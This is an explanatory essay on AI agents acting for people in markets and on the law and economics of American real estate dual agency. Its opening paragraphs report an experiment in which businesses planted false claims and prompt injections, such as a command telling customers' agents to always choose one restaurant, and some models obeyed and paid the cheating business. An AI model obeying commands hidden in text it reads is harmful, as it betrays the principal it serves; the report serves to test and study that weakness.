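Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. A restaurant might invent a Michelin listing, claim 50,000 happy customers or warn of food poisoning at its competitors. Others tried prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary text in the hope that a model would obey them. One command was for customers' agents to always choose a particular restaurant.

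Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts to manipulate it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the strongest prompt injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and after prompt injection they often sent all their payments to the cheating business. The same trick would work in a CV or a dating profile, because an agent has to read those too and they are also written by strangers.

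#### From restaurants to people

The experiment tests only half of a matching problem, because the customers had to choose well among restaurants that would serve anyone who paid.

Agents' habit of taking the first offer could do more harm in markets where both sides choose. If an employer's agent accepts the first adequate applicant, applicants with slower agents, or no agent, lose their chance before anyone has compared the candidates. A platform might reduce the problem by delivering applications in batches, so that nobody gains by being a few seconds faster.

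These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have come out since, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The faults are still worth testing for in any agent that searches for a job or a home.

### A simulated marriage market

*From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which both sides choose. It had 50 men and 50 women, with ages, incomes, education, family backgrounds, housing and looks meant to resemble China's population around 2015. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how much each person would like each possible partner.

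An agent saw up to 25 candidates at a time and considered only those it preferred to its current partner. It learned from past replies what kind of person was likely to accept it. To choose whom to approach, it multiplied how much better off it would be with each candidate by its estimate of the chance that the candidate would accept, with a bonus for candidates it was unsure about. Without the bonus, a candidate worth 20 extra points with a 30% chance of accepting scores 6, and one worth 10 extra points with an 80% chance scores 8, so the agent would approach the second. New couples could break up if either partner found someone better, until the match became permanent at random.

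The table compares these agents with other methods, using averages over 50 runs. A blocking pair is a man and a woman who both prefer each other to the matches they got.

| Method | Average mutual score | Blocking pairs | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 54.87 | 0 | 873 |
| Language model given all the rankings | 54.63 | 9.4 | – |
| Agents that approach whoever they like most | 55.92 | 17.6 | 16,753 |
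| Agents that also learn who will accept | 56.01 | 16.3 | 16,592 |

The agents' average score was about one point in a hundred higher than deferred acceptance's, and nobody had to rank the whole market in advance. But the agents needed 19 times as many proposals, and the score covers only people who ended up with a partner. Learning who would accept was almost no better than approaching the most attractive candidate.

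The language model in the second row had everyone's rankings but left more than nine blocking pairs on average. It followed a method from *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025), which tests how well such models reason about ranked preferences. Deferred acceptance leaves none, and it takes only a few lines of ordinary code. A sensible service would use a language model to work out what people want and deferred acceptance to match them.

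Fan and colleagues also gave one man at a time the knowledge that agents had gained in earlier runs about who tends to accept whom. Of the 50 men, 11 ended up with a partner they ranked higher, 13 did worse and 26 saw no change. The knowledge was no great advantage in this simulation, because knowing who is likely to accept doesn't make anyone more willing to accept. A company with years of data on who replies to whom might therefore help its users less than it expects.

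#### How realistic were the preferences?

The researchers checked the model's scores against a Chinese experiment published in 2023 on how people choose between possible partners. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.7 means two rankings put 85% of pairs in the same order. Across three language models, tau was between 0.67 and 0.71 for men and between 0.50 and 0.65 for women.

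This check is partly circular, because Fan and colleagues based the agents' instructions on the same experiment. They told the male agents to care most about looks and the female agents to care most about housing, income and education. Good agreement therefore mainly shows that the models followed instructions. No one compared the results with actual marriages.

The results for a model without those instructions may be more useful. Its tau fell to 0.29 for men and 0.40 for women, which means it put about 64% and 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. General knowledge about people was a poor guide even to the average man's tastes. An agent that knows the average may still be wrong about its own principal, for example a woman who doesn't care whether a man owns a house.

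### Can anyone predict who will like whom?

An agent that perfectly recorded everything its principal said about themselves might still be unable to tell whom they would like. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested this with two groups of 163 and 187 students. The students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values and ideal partner, in far more detail than most dating profiles. A week or two later, each went on about 12 four-minute speed dates and rated how much they desired each person.

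Apart from measurement error, the researchers separated the variation in ratings into three parts: how much the rater tends to like people, how much people tend to like the person being rated, and the rater's particular liking for that person beyond what those two tendencies would predict. The third part was the largest, at about 35% of the variation, and it is what a matchmaker claims to find.

The study then used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees and can detect complicated interactions between two people's answers. From the questionnaires, the method predicted 4–18% of the variation in how much people liked others in general and 7–27% of the variation in how much others liked them. It predicted none of the variation in liking that was specific to a particular pair.

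A service using such answers could therefore make some progress by working out who is popular. That wouldn't help most users much, because it would send them all to the same few people. Bumble's Bee and Known both give users a written explanation of why two people might suit each other, and a language model can easily produce a convincing one. But earlier research cited by Joel and colleagues found that sharing interests, or fitting the other person's stated ideal, made almost no difference to attraction when people met.

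This result is not conclusive. The students were about 19 or 20, the dates were between men and women, and four minutes is enough only for a first impression. Interest can rise and fall for months before a couple gets together or gives up. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) studied that period by asking 208 single people about 1,065 potential partners over seven months. A conversation with an AI model might also bring out things that a questionnaire misses.

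Hoshino and colleagues describe a more optimistic result from Shang and colleagues. In Shang and colleagues' system, two agents playing the users go through simulated dates, career conflicts and family planning, and another model scores how well they get on. The system reportedly predicted the long-term stability of relationships significantly better than traditional methods, but that is a different task from predicting attraction between strangers. Joel and colleagues point out that the best predictors of how a relationship will go are features of the relationship itself, such as commitment, which don't exist before two people meet. A system would overturn Joel and colleagues' result only if it could predict which of several strangers a person will particularly like, using only what everyone said beforehand.

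#### More candidates or more meetings?

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that rough predictions are good enough if a matchmaker can search millions of people. In its model, each personality is a point in a space with many dimensions, and compatible people are close together. Each person's AI clone is a point slightly away from the person's true position. People can either meet a few others at random and choose the best, or accept the person whose clone best fits their own.

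Liang proves that some finite number of random meetings produces a better match than searching an unlimited number of AI clones. If personality has enough dimensions, two meetings are enough. A bigger pool makes it easier to find a clone that fits but doesn't correct the clones' errors, so the search may match two people whose clones fit only because their errors happen to line up.

The model puts AI matchmakers at a disadvantage by assuming that people must accept the clone's choice. Known and Bee let the people they introduce decide for themselves, so these services can combine a wide search with real meetings. But if Liang is right, much of the benefit comes from the meetings, and a service might help its users more by arranging three short dates than by searching longer for one ideal candidate.

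Hiring may be more predictable than romance, and some of the evidence on it comes from real applicants. Shahidi and colleagues cite one study in which job seekers could do better when interviewed by an AI system rather than a person, and another in which algorithmic help with written applications led to more hires. The second study doesn't show that the applicants chose the right jobs.

### What a duty of competence would demand

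Human advisers are usually expected to serve their clients with reasonable skill. For an AI agent, the same standard would start with being able to predict what its principal prefers. A provider could easily test this by having the agent show its principal 20 pairs of jobs or flats, and ask which they prefer in each, before it contacts anyone. If the agent predicted only 13 of the answers, it would be about as accurate as Fan and colleagues' model was at guessing men's tastes with no guidance, and it shouldn't turn down employers on anyone's behalf.

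The agent also needs to know when to stop and ask the principal. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a central problem in designing agents, and Bansal and colleagues favour agents that assist people rather than replace them when the stakes are high. Taking a job or signing a lease is clearly a high-stakes decision. So is rejecting an unusual offer, because the principal will never hear about an option that the agent discards without asking.

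Providers should test agents under the conditions they will face. The tests should include hundreds of options rather than three, some of them with dishonest descriptions, and offers that arrive at different times, to show whether the agent waits to compare them. They should also describe the same kind of market that the agent will work in, because agents behaved so differently when they thought they were finding jobs rather than schools. Outsiders could run some of these tests. According to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), the first live agent marketplaces already combine tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals.

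Providers also shouldn't promise more than their agents can do. A dating service that can't predict whether two particular people will be attracted to each other shouldn't sell a compatibility score as though it could. It would serve its users better by telling them that the only way to find out is to meet.

Even a good agent can't guarantee a match, because the other person is free to say no, and a careless agent may find one by luck. A provider that judges its agents only by how many matches they make will therefore miss bad decisions and reward agents for talking people into accepting whoever says yes.

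## What rules bind a human broker who serves both buyer and seller?

American real estate brokers usually earn their commission only if a sale closes, so they too have a reason to persuade people to accept any willing buyer or seller. Many also work with both sides. According to *The Agency Mess*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Brobeck, 2019), a single agent deals with both buyer and seller in roughly 10% to 20% of home sales, depending on the area.

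A house sale is closer to an ordinary purchase than hiring or dating is, because the seller mostly cares about the price. That makes it easier to see the problems when one person serves both sides, and American states have spent about forty years writing rules for such arrangements.

### What an agent owes a principal

The general rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow but that state statutes can override. An agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act for them and under their control, and the other person accepts. (Whether software can be that other person is a separate question.) The agent then owes the principal a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the principal's interests first in the matter entrusted to the agent. For a broker, this has three main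 parts:

- Under section 8.01, the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship.
- Under section 8.03, the agent must not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, such as the buyer when the principal is selling.
- Under section 8.05, the agent must not use the principal's confidential information, or pass it on, for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's.

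A broker who represents both buyer and seller therefore breaches section 8.03 unless both clients consent. Under section 8.06, consent is valid only if the broker acts in good faith, deals fairly, and discloses all material facts that the broker knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the client's judgment. The consent must also concern a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the client could expect in the ordinary course of things. A blanket waiver of objections to anything the broker might do is therefore not valid consent.

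Even after both clients agree to share the broker, the broker must deal fairly and in good faith with each of them, tell each client that the broker also acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect that client's judgment.

### A secret worth $30,000

Suppose the seller lists a house at $425,000 and privately tells the broker they would accept as little as $390,000. The buyer offers $385,000 and privately tells the same broker they would pay up to $420,000. Both would accept any price between $390,000 and $420,000.

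The broker seems to have a duty to tell the seller that the buyer would pay up to $420,000, because hardly any fact would affect the seller's judgment more. But the buyer told the broker this in confidence, so the broker also has a duty to the buyer to keep it secret. The same conflict arises over the seller's willingness to accept $390,000. The broker therefore appears to breach a duty to one client or the other, whether or not the broker discloses these figures.

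Under the Restatement, an agent need not disclose facts that a principal has indicated they don't wish to know. So if each client agrees not to hear the other's limit, the broker can keep both numbers secret without breaching either duty. State laws on dual agency, in which one agent or brokerage represents both parties, commonly have the same effect because they make secrecy about price the default.

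But a ban on revealing numbers doesn't settle how the broker should advise both people about the same offer. Suppose the buyer raises the offer to $400,000 and the seller asks whether to take it. An agent loyal only to the seller, who knew the buyer's limit was higher, would recommend holding out. A dual agent who gives that advice is using the buyer's secret against the buyer, but recommending acceptance would mean giving the seller advice the broker knows is bad. The broker could decline to answer, but the California Department of Real Estate's *Agency*, a handbook chapter for brokers, includes explaining and counselling among a broker's fiduciary duties.

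### Dual agency with consent in California

For most of the twentieth century, American brokers generally worked for the seller, even when they took buyers to see houses. Many buyers didn't realise this. Brobeck cites a federal survey from the early 1980s in which 74% of buyers working with a seller's agent thought the agent represented them.

Courts sometimes inferred from a broker's behaviour that the broker had acted for both sides without disclosing it. A client could then cancel the sale even if the arrangement had not harmed them, as the Supreme Court of California's *Hiroshi Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Company* (2016) recounts. In 1986 California became the first of many states to legislate. It allowed dual agency as long as the broker disclosed it and both clients consented.

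A dual agent in California owes both clients "utmost care, integrity, honesty and loyalty". California's *Civil Code section 2079.17* requires brokers to disclose whom they represent "as soon as practicable", but the written confirmation can come as late as the purchase contract. By then, a buyer may have been discussing their budget with the broker for weeks.

California Civil Code section 2079.21 bars the broker in the example from revealing the $390,000 or the $420,000 without express permission from the client concerned. The rule used to cover only price limits, but the California Association of Realtors notes that since January 2019 it has also covered each client's finances, motives and bargaining position. Without permission, the broker therefore can't tell the buyer that the seller is divorcing and needs to move by June.

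#### Two salespeople in one firm

In the *Horiike* case, Chris Cortazzo, a salesperson at Coldwell Banker, marketed a Malibu house for the seller as having about 15,000 square feet of living space. The buyer, Hiroshi Horiike, had his own salesperson, Chizuko Namba, at another of the firm's offices. Two years after buying the house, he noticed that its building permit listed a 9,224-square-foot house, a 746-square-foot guest house, a 1,080-square-foot garage and a basement of unstated size.

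Cortazzo had given an earlier couple a handwritten warning to have a specialist check the home's living area. He gave Horiike no such note, although he sent him the permit and a standard form recommending an appraiser. Horiike sued, and Cortazzo replied that he had represented only the seller.

The court disagreed. Coldwell Banker had agreed to represent both sides, and a salesperson acts only on the firm's behalf, so Cortazzo, like the firm, owed Horiike a duty to find out and disclose facts affecting the home's value. The court left open whether he had breached that duty.

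The firm objected that this would force salespeople to betray their original clients' confidences. The court agreed that the worry was significant but thought it arose in any dual agency, whether one person or one firm served both sides. The problem didn't arise in this case, because Cortazzo could have told Horiike about the discrepancy without revealing any of the seller's secrets. The court added that a dual agent can't have a duty to one client that requires breaching a duty to the other.

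A dual agent in California owes each client loyalty only as far as loyalty to the other allows. The agent must tell the buyer about a leaking roof, because the seller has no right to hide it. But neither client is entitled to have the agent push for a better price on their behalf, even though both are promised loyalty in the official form.

### Designated agency

Other states have tried to give each client an advocate again by treating two people in one brokerage as if they worked for rival firms. Colorado requires a firm with more than one broker to name who will work with each client. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Relationships between brokers and the public* limits the client's relationship to that person, excluding the firm and its other brokers. Legally, the other brokers aren't presumed to know what that person knows. In *Horiike*, by contrast, the firm's duty to the buyer extended to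 information that only the seller's salesperson had.

In the example, one broker would know the $420,000 and another the $390,000, and each could advise their own client to hold out. Each broker still owes their own client the full set of duties, but neither client can expect loyalty from the firm. The firm must disclose the arrangement to both clients in writing.

Alabama made a similar change on 1 October 2025. Two licensees in the same firm can now each owe their own client full fiduciary duties, including confidentiality, according to the state regulator's guide *Understanding Designated Single Agency* (Burr, 2025). Dual agency now exists in Alabama only when one person acts for both buyer and seller, and it still requires everyone's written informed consent.

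The arrangement relies on an information wall, a barrier that keeps the two brokers from sharing their clients' confidential information, which complicates supervision. Under Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Brokerage firm acting as a transaction broker; affiliated licensees; designated agents*, the supervising broker takes a neutral role, but each designated agent may share a client's confidential information with the supervisor to get advice for that client. The supervisor can therefore learn both the $390,000 and the $420,000. In Alabama, by contrast, if the broker in charge of a firm personally represents one client, the colleague representing the other can't share confidential information with that broker. Burr warns that the broker in charge could face a charge of improper supervision if a violation goes unnoticed as a result.

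Money is a problem as well as information, because the firm still earns more by keeping both halves of the commission. Brobeck reports that firms reward in-house sales with bonuses, better commission splits and referrals. A broker recruited by the seller's agent to represent the buyer may also feel indebted to that colleague. Under Alaska law, in the text published by LegalFix, having separate designated licensees for the two sides creates neither dual agency nor a conflict of interest for the firm, but the firm still has the same reasons to prefer an in-house sale.

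The Texas Occupations Code's *Broker Acting as Intermediary* (2024) lets a firm serve both clients as an "intermediary", which must be fair and impartial, and appoint a different person to advise each one. Both clients must consent in writing, and the consent document must state where the firm expects its pay to come from. The intermediary can't reveal that the seller would take less than the asking price unless the seller gives separate written instructions to do so.

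### Transaction brokers in Florida

Florida Statutes section 475.278, *Authorized brokerage relationships* (2025), forbids anyone to represent both buyer and seller as a fiduciary, even if they disclose it. A broker can instead help both as a transaction broker, who facilitates the deal without owing full loyalty to either. Brokers have this role unless they and the client establish another relationship in writing.

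The same statute lists the duties of a single agent (who represents one side), a transaction broker, and a broker who has no brokerage relationship with the person they are dealing with.

| Duty | Single agent | Transaction broker | No relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and fair dealing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting for money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing known hidden facts that affect the home's value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
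| Skill, care and diligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passing on offers promptly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Full | Limited | No |
| Loyalty | Yes | No | No |
| Obedience | Yes | No | No |
| Full disclosure | Yes | No | No |

Under limited confidentiality, the broker must still keep private both numbers in the example, each side's motives, and anything else a client asks the broker not to share. The contradiction disappears because the broker no longer has a duty of full disclosure, and so doesn't have to tell the seller about the buyer's $420,000 or help the seller get that amount.

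Someone who starts with a transaction broker may never learn any of this. Florida requires written notices from single agents and from brokers with no brokerage relationship, but not from a broker who acts as a transaction broker from the start. The notice rules also exclude ordinary rentals, so a renter may not get a notice either.

A client who already has a single agent gets more warning. The broker can become a transaction broker only after the client signs a form stating that the parties are "giving up their rights to the undivided loyalty of the licensee". The wording is clear, but the form can be part of the original listing agreement. A seller could apparently sign it before any buyer has appeared, then tell the broker about the $390,000 while the broker is still loyal only to the seller. Kansas is stricter when the broker who personally listed a house moves into a neutral role. The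 seller's written consent must then name the buyer, and the seller must sign it before the broker presents any offer.

A neutral broker may also have less to find out. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Transaction-broker* requires transaction brokers to disclose harmful facts they actually know, but doesn't require them to inspect a property for the buyer or check what the seller tells them. A buyer like Horiike would have a weaker claim under that rule than under California's duty to learn and disclose, and would probably have to show that the broker knew the advertised area was wrong.

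The law doesn't always protect price secrets by default. The Kansas Legislature's *1997 Session Laws of Kansas* (1997) let transaction brokers in commercial sales reveal what either side would pay or accept unless the parties forbade it. A company that knew this could tell its broker to keep quiet or not reveal its limit, but few people buying their first home would think to do either.

### What a ban on dual agency leaves in place

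Sources differ on which states ban dual agency. Brobeck names eight: Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Kansas, Maryland, Oklahoma, Texas and Vermont. Casaplorer's *Which States Illegalized the Dual Agency?* also lists eight, but includes Wyoming instead of Maryland. An undated National Association of Realtors survey of state law counts only four.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a ban. Florida explicitly bans dual agency, and Colorado Revised Statutes' *Dual agent* (2026) forbids brokers to establish it with buyers, sellers, landlords or tenants. Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Written agency agreements; written transaction brokerage agreements* also forbids it. The other two states' statutes are harder to classify. Alaska Statutes' *Licensee relationships* (2017) barred a licensee from serving more than one party but made several exceptions, including one for a "neutral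 licensee", and Texas allows intermediaries. Casaplorer also wrongly reports that Colorado doesn't allow designated agents, when the state's statute provides for them.

Florida, Colorado and Kansas ban brokers from claiming to be loyal to both buyer and seller, but one person can still serve both as a transaction broker. Inman (2004) reported that when Alaska was considering its law, critics complained that it would only reduce brokers' liability.

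The critics had a point, since a client can't sue for breach of a duty that the broker no longer owes. But an honest promise of limited help may be better than a promise of loyalty that the broker can't keep. Florida's transition form gives a seller a more accurate idea of what to expect on price than California's promise of utmost loyalty to both sides, though California's rule gives buyers more help finding out what is wrong with the house.

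### Brokerages that take only one side

A brokerage that represents only buyers, or only sellers, can keep every duty to its clients. The buyer's $420,000 maximum and the seller's $390,000 minimum stay with separate companies, and nobody has to consent to divided loyalty. The drawback is that a buyers-only firm has no listings of its own to show its clients.

Firms of this kind, called exclusive buyer brokers, first appeared while ordinary brokers still legally worked for sellers. Brobeck reports that only a handful survive, partly because other brokers discriminated against them. He thinks that completely separating the two sides would reduce conflicts of interest and make brokers compete more on commission. But he doesn't expect American states to require it, given the industry's influence.

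Even a firm that represents only buyers can have two clients who want the same house. Under section 8.04 of the Restatement, agents must not assist their principal's competitors, and rival bidders look very much like competitors. Horiike signed a form accepting that the firm might represent several buyers. Representing only buyers keeps a buyer's secrets from the seller's broker, but the buyers' broker must still decide which client hears about a good house first.

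### Should clients be able to agree to it?

The simplest argument for allowing dual agency is that adults can decide what help they want. A buyer may trust a broker they have worked with for years, and then want to buy a house that the same broker is selling. A strict ban would make one of the two clients find another broker.

One broker can also save time, and may preserve a deal that two brokers would lose. In the example, the $425,000 asking price and the $385,000 offer are $40,000 apart, and two brokers might conclude that their clients will never agree. A broker who knows both limits can see that the clients will agree if they keep talking. But even encouraging them to continue reveals something about those limits. A seller who knows that the broker has heard the buyer's limit may reasonably infer from "don't give up yet" that the buyer's limit is above $390,000.

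Casaplorer suggests that a dual agent might accept a 5% commission where 6% is standard, which would save $4,000 on a $400,000 house. Brobeck found no evidence that American brokers who act as neutral facilitators charge less than those who represent a client. In England, where one estate agent usually deals with both sides, a consumer survey put the average commission at 1.4%, compared with a typical 5% to 6% in the United States.

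The main argument against dual agency is the broker's own incentive. Brobeck imagines a seller with two offers, one of $300,000 from a buyer who has their own agent and one of $290,000 from a buyer who would use the seller's agent. At a 6% commission split equally, the seller's agent would earn $9,000 on the higher offer, but $17,400 on the lower one because there is no other agent to share the commission with. Recommending the lower offer would earn the agent $8,400 more and cost the seller $9,400 after commission.

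Keeping quiet about price limits does not prevent this, since the broker can favour one buyer without revealing anyone's secrets. In a survey of 500 agents and brokers that Brobeck cites, 58% called it unacceptable or undesirable for one agent to represent both sides. Research on whether buyers or sellers lose money from in-house sales was inconclusive when he wrote.

It seems reasonable to let clients give up having a broker who negotiates the price on their behalf, if they know they are doing it. The case for allowing dual agency therefore depends heavily on how well clients understand what they sign.

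### How informed is the consent?

Most people misunderstand whom a real estate agent must represent. In an October 2018 survey of 1,004 American adults, half believed that agents must always represent the person they are working with, and another 16% thought this was almost always so. When the survey listed the roles an agent could have, 55% said they didn't understand the differences. Brobeck suspects the true share is higher, because people tend to overestimate what they know.

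Disclosure forms are meant to correct this, but the Consumer Federation of America (2020) found that they are often late, legalistic and incomplete. State disclosure laws use more than 50 terms for seven possible roles, and one of those terms, "designated agent", can mean different things in different states. People faced with long, confusing documents tend to give up and hope the law will protect them.

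Some brokers don't tell buyers whom they represent. In January 2019, a Consumer Federation researcher posing as a buyer called 30 agents who were selling homes in eight local markets. Nineteen were willing to work with the caller and said nothing about whom they represented. Another four stated or implied that they could represent the caller, and seven made clear that they couldn't. Several agents asked how much the caller was willing to spend. A buyer who answered would have told the seller's agent their limit before seeing any form.

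Thirty calls are a small sample, but an older test had a similar result. In the 1990s, Massachusetts officials sent people posing as buyers to the state's 45 largest real estate firms, and none of the firms gave them a disclosure form.

Buyers may also agree because they mistakenly hope the shared agent will tell them how low the seller would go. Nolo's *Pros and Cons of Using a Dual Agent* says a dual agent isn't allowed to do that. A legal note from Michigan Realtors says many agents wrongly believe that a client's consent ends all their fiduciary duties. It also says an agent has to disclose the relevant facts behind the divided loyalty as well as its existence. The extra $8,400 in Brobeck's example would surely be one of those facts.

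Earlier disclosure would help. Vermont's brokers must give people the Vermont Real Estate Commission's *Mandatory Consumer Disclosure* before any confidential discussion or viewing. The form states that they are only customers for now and should not reveal anything that could harm their bargaining position. A buyer who reads it can avoid revealing the $420,000 figure.

Since January 2026, Texas has also required brokers to have a written agreement with a home buyer before showing them a property, or before presenting an offer if there is no viewing. The agreement must state whether the broker represents the buyer, according to Texas Realtors' *New laws from the 89th Texas Legislature* (2025). The same law ended subagency, under which a broker could work with a buyer while owing loyalty to the seller. A broker who only shows the property may give its size, price and terms, but not opinions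 or advice.

Earlier and clearer forms don't make dual agency easier to refuse. Michael Drouillard argues in a Canadian law journal that consent to dual agency tends to be compulsory in practice because brokers routinely obtain it through standard forms. Brobeck describes a similar pressure on American sellers. The broker first promises to represent only the seller, then finds a buyer and asks the seller to accept dual agency, and the seller agrees for fear of losing the sale. Brobeck would ban dual agency and stop brokers from changing roles during a transaction, so that no seller has to make that choice after a buyer has been found.

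## Do clients lose when one broker serves both sides?

Brobeck's proposed ban would be easier to justify if buyers or sellers measurably lost out by sharing a broker. Economists have looked for such losses in house sale records. Most study in-house sales, in which one brokerage represents both buyer and seller, but some count only sales in which one person represents both. Economists often call both kinds of sale dual agency, so their figures don't all measure the same thing.

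### A misleading comparison

In 2012 the online brokerage Redfin compared 230,000 sales in 22 American markets. Homes sold for an average of 95.6% of the list price when one agent represented both sides, and 97.2% when buyer and seller had separate agents, Inman reported. Redfin's chief executive, Glenn Kelman, calculated that the difference would cost the seller of a $300,000 house $4,800. Redfin mainly represents buyers and doesn't allow dual agency, so it had a business interest in the result.

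This gap may reflect differences between local markets rather than the effect of sharing an agent. One agent served both sides in 59.2% of sales in Baltimore County, Maryland, but in only 5.2% in Travis County, Texas. Suppose a weak market and a strong market each have 1,000 sales, and one agent serves both sides in 59% of sales in the weak market and 5% in the strong one. Homes sell for 94% of list price in the weak market and 98% in the strong one, whether or not the buyer and seller share an agent. Across both markets, homes then sell for an average of about 94.3% of list price with a shared agent and 96.8% with separate agents. That gap is larger than Redfin's, even though sharing an agent didn't affect any sale price in the example.

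The list price is also a poor benchmark. If an agent persuades a seller to ask $310,000 instead of $300,000, and the house sells for $295,000 either way, the ratio of sale price to list price drops from 98.3% to 95.2% even though the seller has lost nothing.

### Which homes sell through dual agency?

Homes sold through dual agency differ from other homes even within one region. Li and Waller examined 313,192 listings in central Virginia from 1999 to 2015 in *Causation of Dual Agency Transactions?* (2018). About 12% of the listings ended in dual agency.

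| | Dual agency | Other listings |
|---|---|---|
| Sold within a few days | 17.4% | 4.3% |
| Average number of photos | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Corporate owner | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| Bank-owned | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Average list price | $235,567 | $246,134 |

Nearly 40% of the other listings never sold, which exaggerates the difference in quick sales. Among homes that sold, about 17% of those with one broker serving both sides sold quickly, compared with about 7% of the others.

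This is a selection problem because the homes in the two groups would probably have sold for different prices even with the same kind of agent. A home that sells in three days may be unusually attractive, which would make dual agency look good for sellers, or underpriced, which would make dual agency look bad. Researchers can adjust for size, age and location, but sales records rarely mention a damp basement or a new kitchen. The people differ too. A buyer who rings the number on a "for sale" sign often has no agent and may have little experience of bargaining.

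### How an average of zero can hide losses

In *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2014) studied 10,888 home sales on Long Island, New York, between 2004 and 2007. They adjusted for the list price, for differences between zip codes in each year, and for lasting differences between agents and between agencies. They also tested whether hidden differences between the homes could explain their results. Dual agency had no overall effect on the sale price, but they found two opposing effects on it.

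*Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, an earlier version of the study, describes two ways an agent serving both sides can favor one of them. An agent who expects an in-house buyer to accept a high price can get the seller to ask for more, which benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. In other sales, the agent presses the seller to accept less, which benefits the buyer. Evidence of the first practice was clearest in very fast sales, where both list and sale prices were significantly higher under dual agency.

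In the earlier example, the seller would accept $390,000 and the buyer would pay $420,000. Separate agents might have settled on $405,000. If a dual agent gets $415,000 in one such sale and $395,000 in another, the average is still $405,000. But the buyer in the first sale has paid $10,000 more than with separate agents, the seller in the second has received $10,000 less, and the two people who gained won't compensate them.

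Kadiyali and colleagues found little evidence that banning dual agency would increase welfare. That is a reasonable conclusion about buyers and sellers as a group, since the seller receives whatever the buyer overpays. It is less reassuring about loyalty, which a broker owes to each client separately.

Johnson, Lin and Xie (2015), in *Dual Agent Distortions in Real Estate Transactions*, also found no effect on the average price. When they separated the sales by type of owner, dual agency was associated with a 6.35% higher price on agents' own homes, a 5.14% lower price on bank-owned homes and a 25.10% lower price on government-owned homes. On a $300,000 home, that is about $19,000 more, $15,400 less and $75,300 less, respectively. According to Li and Waller's summary, the effect wasn't significant for homes owned by individuals or corporations.

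The pattern fits the agents' incentives. An agent selling their own house keeps all of an extra $1,000, while an agent selling a client's house at a 6% commission gets at most $60 of it. A bank or government office may also watch its agent less closely than a family selling its only home does. But a 25% discount is so large that some of it may reflect the condition of the houses.

### Two studies that found sellers losing

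Deng, Seiler and Sun (2019), in *Brokerage Choice, Dual Agency and Housing Market Strength*, used a better method to account for hidden quality. They studied sales in Hampton Roads, Virginia, from 1993 to 2013, focusing on homes that had sold more than once. If a home had previously sold for more than its recorded features predicted, they took this as a sign of quality that the records missed.

They then combined a model of prices with a model of which homes sell in-house. The combined estimate is unbiased if either model is correct, though neither can account for factors missing from the data. Prices were 1.31% lower for in-house sales and 1.89% lower when a single agent served both sides. The average home sold for about $190,000, so a 1.89% loss is roughly $3,600. Simpler regressions gave smaller losses of about 0.9% and 1.1%.

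This contradicts the finding of no average effect. The difference may be partly because Deng and colleagues studied twenty years that included weak markets, in which they found in-house sales to be more common. Neither study captures the full effect on price, because both adjust for the list price. This adjustment helps account for hidden quality, but it also leaves out any loss from the agent persuading the seller to ask too little.

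Some brokerages are also better at finding buyers in-house. A firm with an unusually high share of in-house business (one standard deviation above average) got about 1% more for its in-house sales, which would offset much of the loss. But it also got 0.8% more for its other sales, so it may have been a better firm overall.

The largest study, Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), analysed about 6.8 million American sales from 2023 to 2025, 4.7% of them with the same agent on both sides. Zillow compared each sale price with its own automated estimate of the home's value from three months before the sale, updated for local price changes. It excluded homes already on the market at that point, so the list price couldn't distort the comparison as it could in Redfin's study. The typical seller with a dual agent lost about $2,165.

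The national total is much less certain than the loss per home. Dividing $1.49 billion by $2,165 gives about 688,000 sales, but 4.7% of 6.8 million is only about 320,000. Zillow started with more than 15 million sales and may have extended its estimate to those it excluded for incomplete data.

Zillow also has a commercial interest in the debate over private listings, which the same analysis covers. In *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*, Garza (2026) reports that Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, was not surprised by the direction of the results but said the billion-dollar totals rested on very strong assumptions. Carrillo, who was mainly discussing private listings, added that buyers lose too, because someone who saves 1% on a home they didn't really want may be worse off than if they had paid more for the right one.

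### Steering buyers to the wrong house

Sale prices don't show whether the buyer got the right house. Han and Hong's *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (2015) studied this question using more than 200,000 sales in a large North American metropolitan area between 2001 and 2009. About 20% were in-house, far more than would be expected if buyers chose houses without regard to who listed them. In that case, a brokerage with 2% of the listings would sell in-house to about 2% of its buyers. The ten largest brokerages handled roughly 2% of sales each, but 22% of their deals were in-house.

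Some of the excess is innocent, because a brokerage may know its own listings well or specialise in the neighbourhood where its buyers want to live. But an agent can also steer a buyer towards in-house listings by showing them first, or by choosing unattractive outside homes for the early visits. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) also says that agents disparage other properties, and that listing agents delay viewings by outside buyers while they look for buyers of their own.

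Han and Hong estimated each buyer's tastes from the house they bought and the prices of its features. If an extra bedroom added $20,000 to the price of similar houses, they inferred that it was worth about that much to the buyer. They could then estimate how much the buyer would have valued comparable houses inside and outside the brokerage, after subtracting the price of each. In their model, a buyer stays in-house when

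*V*(in) + *s* ≥ *V*(out) − *c*

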